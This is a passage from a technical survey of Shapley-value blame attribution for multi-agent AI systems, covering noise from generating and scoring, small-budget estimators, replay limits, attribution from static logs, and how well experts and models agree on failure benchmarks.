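An agent's Shapley blame can differ from the sum of its actions' shares. Suppose a harm requires nine actions by agent A and one by agent B. With actions as players, each action gets 0.1 of the harm, so A's total is 0.9 and B's is 0.1. With agents as players, each agent gets 0.5 because both are necessary. Tang and colleagues' agent scores are sums of action shares, so an agent can get more blame just because it took more actions.

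Using agents as players has practical advantages over using recorded steps. A recorded step may no longer make sense after an earlier one changes, but the agents still exist when a run takes a different course. There are also fewer agents than steps. The economy's 10 agents form only 1,024 coalitions, and running each once would take about 173,000 model calls.

But the estimates would then include the outcome noise that Tang and colleagues' replays avoid. If a harm has a probability of about 0.2 in every coalition, running each coalition once would leave a standard error of 0.09 in each agent's blame, while the average share could be at most 0.02. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 75 runs of each coalition, or 13 million calls.

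### Noise from generating and from scoring

A language model often has to judge the outcome as well, which adds a second source of noise. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) measured both sources in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, where the players are customer reviews instead of agents. GPT-4o answers a question about a product by summarising the reviews in a coalition, then scores the summary from 0 to 10.

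They repeated both steps three times for every subset of five reviews, and attributed 53% of the variance to writing the summary and 47% to scoring it. This split understates the share from scoring, because they measured the writing variance as the variance of the summaries' average scores, and an average of three scores still contains a third of the scoring variance. After correcting for this, writing accounts for about 44% and scoring for 56%.

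In a further test, they recomputed the Shapley values of four reviews six times with different numbers of repetitions.

| Summaries per coalition | Scores per summary | Variance of the Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.158 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.151 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.079 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.062 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.032 |

If each summary gets two scores, writing a second summary should halve the variance, but here the variance fell to about a fifth of its original value. Six repeats of one question are too few to measure a variance precisely, so the table is more reliable for the direction of the effects than for their size.

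Scoring the same summary more times cannot remove the noise from writing it. With the corrected split, scoring one summary four times should leave 58% of the variance. In a test with five questions, Ye and Yoganarasimhan found that the variance fell from about 0.25 to 0.05, which is close to what four scores would achieve if scoring were the only source of noise. The test therefore probably reused the same summaries. For their main study, they chose one summary and four scores, which cost about $1.30 per question with eight reviews.

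Running a team of agents corresponds to writing the summary, and judging the transcript corresponds to scoring the summary. The earlier setup formula gives the best number of scores per transcript. If a rollout takes ten times as much of the budget as a score and the noise splits in the same way, the investigator should score each transcript three or four times. Coalition variance would lower this number.

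#### Errors that averaging does not remove

Averaging removes only a judge's random errors. Ye and Yoganarasimhan note that language models tend to favour their own writing. If the judge is the same model as one of the agents, its error rate may change when that agent joins, which would bias the agent's blame as the faulty collision sensor biased C's.

As a check, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored the summaries. The two sets of Shapley values correlated at 0.915, although the two models' rankings of the summaries correlated at only 0.788. Both models could still share a bias that this comparison would not detect.

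A faulty judge can also distort the result of the point-of-commitment rule. If the judge sometimes marks a harmful run as harmless, redrawing will seem to help at every step, and with enough reruns the rule will select the last step. Shah recommends using fixed rules where possible to check outcomes, such as whether the agent issued a refund.

### Rankings from a small budget

In *SkillShapley*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested estimators on the written instructions that guide a single agent through a task. The players are 9 to 11 blocks of instructions, and a coalition's value is the agent's success rate on three test tasks when it sees only the coalition's blocks. They evaluated every version of each set of instructions, 512 to 2,048 per set, then checked how closely each estimator matched the resulting Shapley values with a cap of 243 to 363 versions.

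Liu and colleagues' method prioritizes versions that differ by one block from many already tested, because each such pair gives a marginal contribution. In one trial, 99 versions gave 206 contributions, compared with 130 from random orders. At small budgets, the method had lower error than random orders, whether or not those were paired. Liu and colleagues describe its estimates as biased because, by design, it samples more where contributions vary most. They intend it for ranking blocks rather than measuring exact shares.

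The reference values are themselves uncertain, since each version was tried on only three tasks. If every result were as unpredictable as a coin toss, the Shapley values from the complete set of versions would have standard errors of about 0.06 to 0.07. The real noise is probably lower, because the researchers set the model's temperature, which controls its randomness, to zero. Still, their example of a low-value block, at −0.019, could easily have no effect. Their example of a high-value block is 0.116.

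Liu and colleagues also found that success fell fastest when they removed blocks in order of Shapley value. However, they calculated these success rates from the same stored results as the rankings, so removing blocks that ranked high by luck would also appear to lower success.

### What replays cannot reproduce

Setting the temperature to zero does not make a hosted model fully repeatable. Ye and Yoganarasimhan found small differences between repeated summaries at zero temperature. Shah explains that rounding errors depend on how the provider groups requests and can change the output. Shah's system therefore reports how often a replay reproduces the recorded actions. A local model that handles one request at a time with a fixed seed can replay a run exactly.

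Inexact replay does not bias estimates of expected harm, since every rollout is still a valid draw from the policy. It matters more when the investigator wants to use common random numbers or explain one event. The problem is more serious if the provider replaces the model, because new rollouts then come from a different policy.

Tools with real side effects are harder to handle, because thousands of rollouts of a support team could issue thousands of refunds. Shah's demonstrations use mock tools, and the system does not cover real ones. A mock tool that only repeats recorded answers fails when a changed run makes a request that was not recorded. The investigator then needs a simulator of the tool, and its accuracy limits the accuracy of the blame estimates.

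Replaying agents' actions can also attribute harm to them that the environment caused. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) simulates payment systems in which messages arrive late, twice or not at all. The agents follow fixed programs instead of language models, so replays are exact. In 365 of 545 test episodes, planted message faults caused the loss. A method that could change only the agent's actions attributed the loss to the agent in all 365, for a total of $114,383. Sharma points out that this result was inevitable because the method did not include messages among the possible causes.

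Computing Shapley values with message faults as the players can identify causes that repairing one fault at a time misses. In 70 episodes, either of two faults was enough to cause the loss, so repairing only one didn't prevent it, and both faults scored zero. The Shapley method ranked a true cause first in all 70.

### Shapley values from static logs

Often nobody can rerun the team, and only the log remains. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, fit a causal model to such logs. The method has four main steps:

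1. Draw a graph that links two steps if the output of one is part of the input of the other.
2. Reverse every link, so that the graph leads from a failure back to its possible sources.
3. Estimate each agent's Shapley value by sampling coalitions.
4. Multiply this value by the predicted improvement if that agent had performed normally, and blame the agent with the highest product.

A separate module finds the critical step. The reversed links help trace a failure backwards, but Ma and colleagues also describe them as pointing from cause to effect, which contradicts their own example. If a data collector sends bad data to an analyst, the collector's mistake causes the analyst's failure, so causation runs in the same direction as the data.

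The larger problem is that a log of the whole team contains no data on smaller coalitions, so the model has to predict the harm for every coalition except the full team. If the model's assumptions are wrong, sampling more coalitions reduces the variance of the estimates but doesn't remove the bias from those assumptions.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs in which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for automatically designed and hand-designed teams, with GPT-4o as the judge.

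| Method | Agent, automatic | Agent, by hand | Step, automatic | Step, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the whole log | 54.3 | 55.2 | 12.5 | 5.3 |
| Judge reads step by step | 35.2 | 34.5 | 25.5 | 7.0 |
| Causal model with Shapley values | 48.5 | 56.8 | 36.2 | 18.2 |

The causal model was clearly better at finding the right step, but for automatically designed teams the judge that read the whole log named the right agent more often. This contradicts Ma and colleagues' statement that the causal model beat every alternative on every measure. Without the Shapley values, the causal model's accuracy on automatically designed teams fell from 48.5% to 42.1% for agents and from 36.2% to 24.5% for steps. The values therefore helped to find the expected answer, but the benchmark has no correct shares of blame to compare them with.

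In a second experiment, a language model used the diagnosis to repair the faulty step in 50 failed runs, and the team reran the task from there. The team succeeded 37.8% of the time, compared with 15.4% without repair and 18.3% after a random change. This is better evidence that the diagnoses are useful, but the experiment did not compare them with diagnoses from a model judge.

### How far experts and models agree

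Two benchmarks from 2026 show more clearly what people and models can learn from a log. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failed runs with complete records, including each agent's instructions and inputs. The table shows how often its main method, which lets a language model search the record, found the agent and the step that experts had chosen. The model also had the correct answer to the team's task.

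| Available information | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Complete record | 66% | 30% |
| Complete record and reruns | 67% | 33% |

Complete records helped far more than reruns, which led to the correct step in only six more of the 220 cases. The reruns only checked candidates the model had already picked from the log, so they could help little if the decisive step was not among them. These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

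The experts also disagreed on some cases before discussing them. Their agreement was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If a checker should have caught a mistake but missed it, the labels give the checker all the blame. The Shapley value would divide the blame between the checker and the agent that made the mistake, because the failure needed both errors. A benchmark with one correct answer per failure cannot test this division.

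*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) rejects the idea that a failure has a single cause. In 289 logs, three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. These figures imply that if one expert marks a step, the chance that another given expert also marks it is about 48%.

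Some of this disagreement is about which baseline to use. In one of their examples, one analyst thinks the team should have searched the web first, while another accepts starting with code. The analysts are comparing the same action with different ideas of what the team should have done.

In and colleagues had language models mark the steps several times and ranked the steps by how often the models marked them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best model's agreement with the experts' ranking was 0.44 for hand-designed teams and 0.79 for automatically designed ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. They conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are. The scores show that models can predict expert opinion, but they don't show that changing the steps experts agree on would have changed the outcome.

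### What logs can establish without intervention

A complete log records what each agent did, in what order, and which agents received each message. It can sometimes clear an agent of blame for an event. Replacing the agent with the baseline would not have changed that run if the agent did exactly what the baseline would have done at every step, or if nothing it did could have reached the other agents, their tools or their surroundings.

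Many logs of the full team give a good estimate of v(everyone), but of no other coalition value. Suppose the warehouse logs show a collision in 20% of shifts with all three robots running. A's blame could still be 0.10, as in the original table, 0.18 if A causes all the added risk, or 0 if A is a null agent.

Logs can sometimes replace rollouts of smaller coalitions if the agents act randomly and the log records the probability of each action. Runs in which an agent happened to choose the safe action at every step, weighted for how likely those choices were, show what would have happened with a safe stand-in. But such runs become rare as the number of steps or agents grows. An agent that chooses the safe action 90% of the time does so at every step in only 2.8% of 34-step runs. For five such agents at once, the figure is about 2 in 100 million.

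Logs from days when an agent was out of service contain information about smaller coalitions, but they can bias the estimates if the reason for the agent's absence also affects the risk. If a manager takes C out of service on the busiest days, the days without C may have more collisions, and C will seem to make the warehouse safer. Choosing the days at random would remove this bias, and each day without C would count as a rollout of the coalition of A and B.
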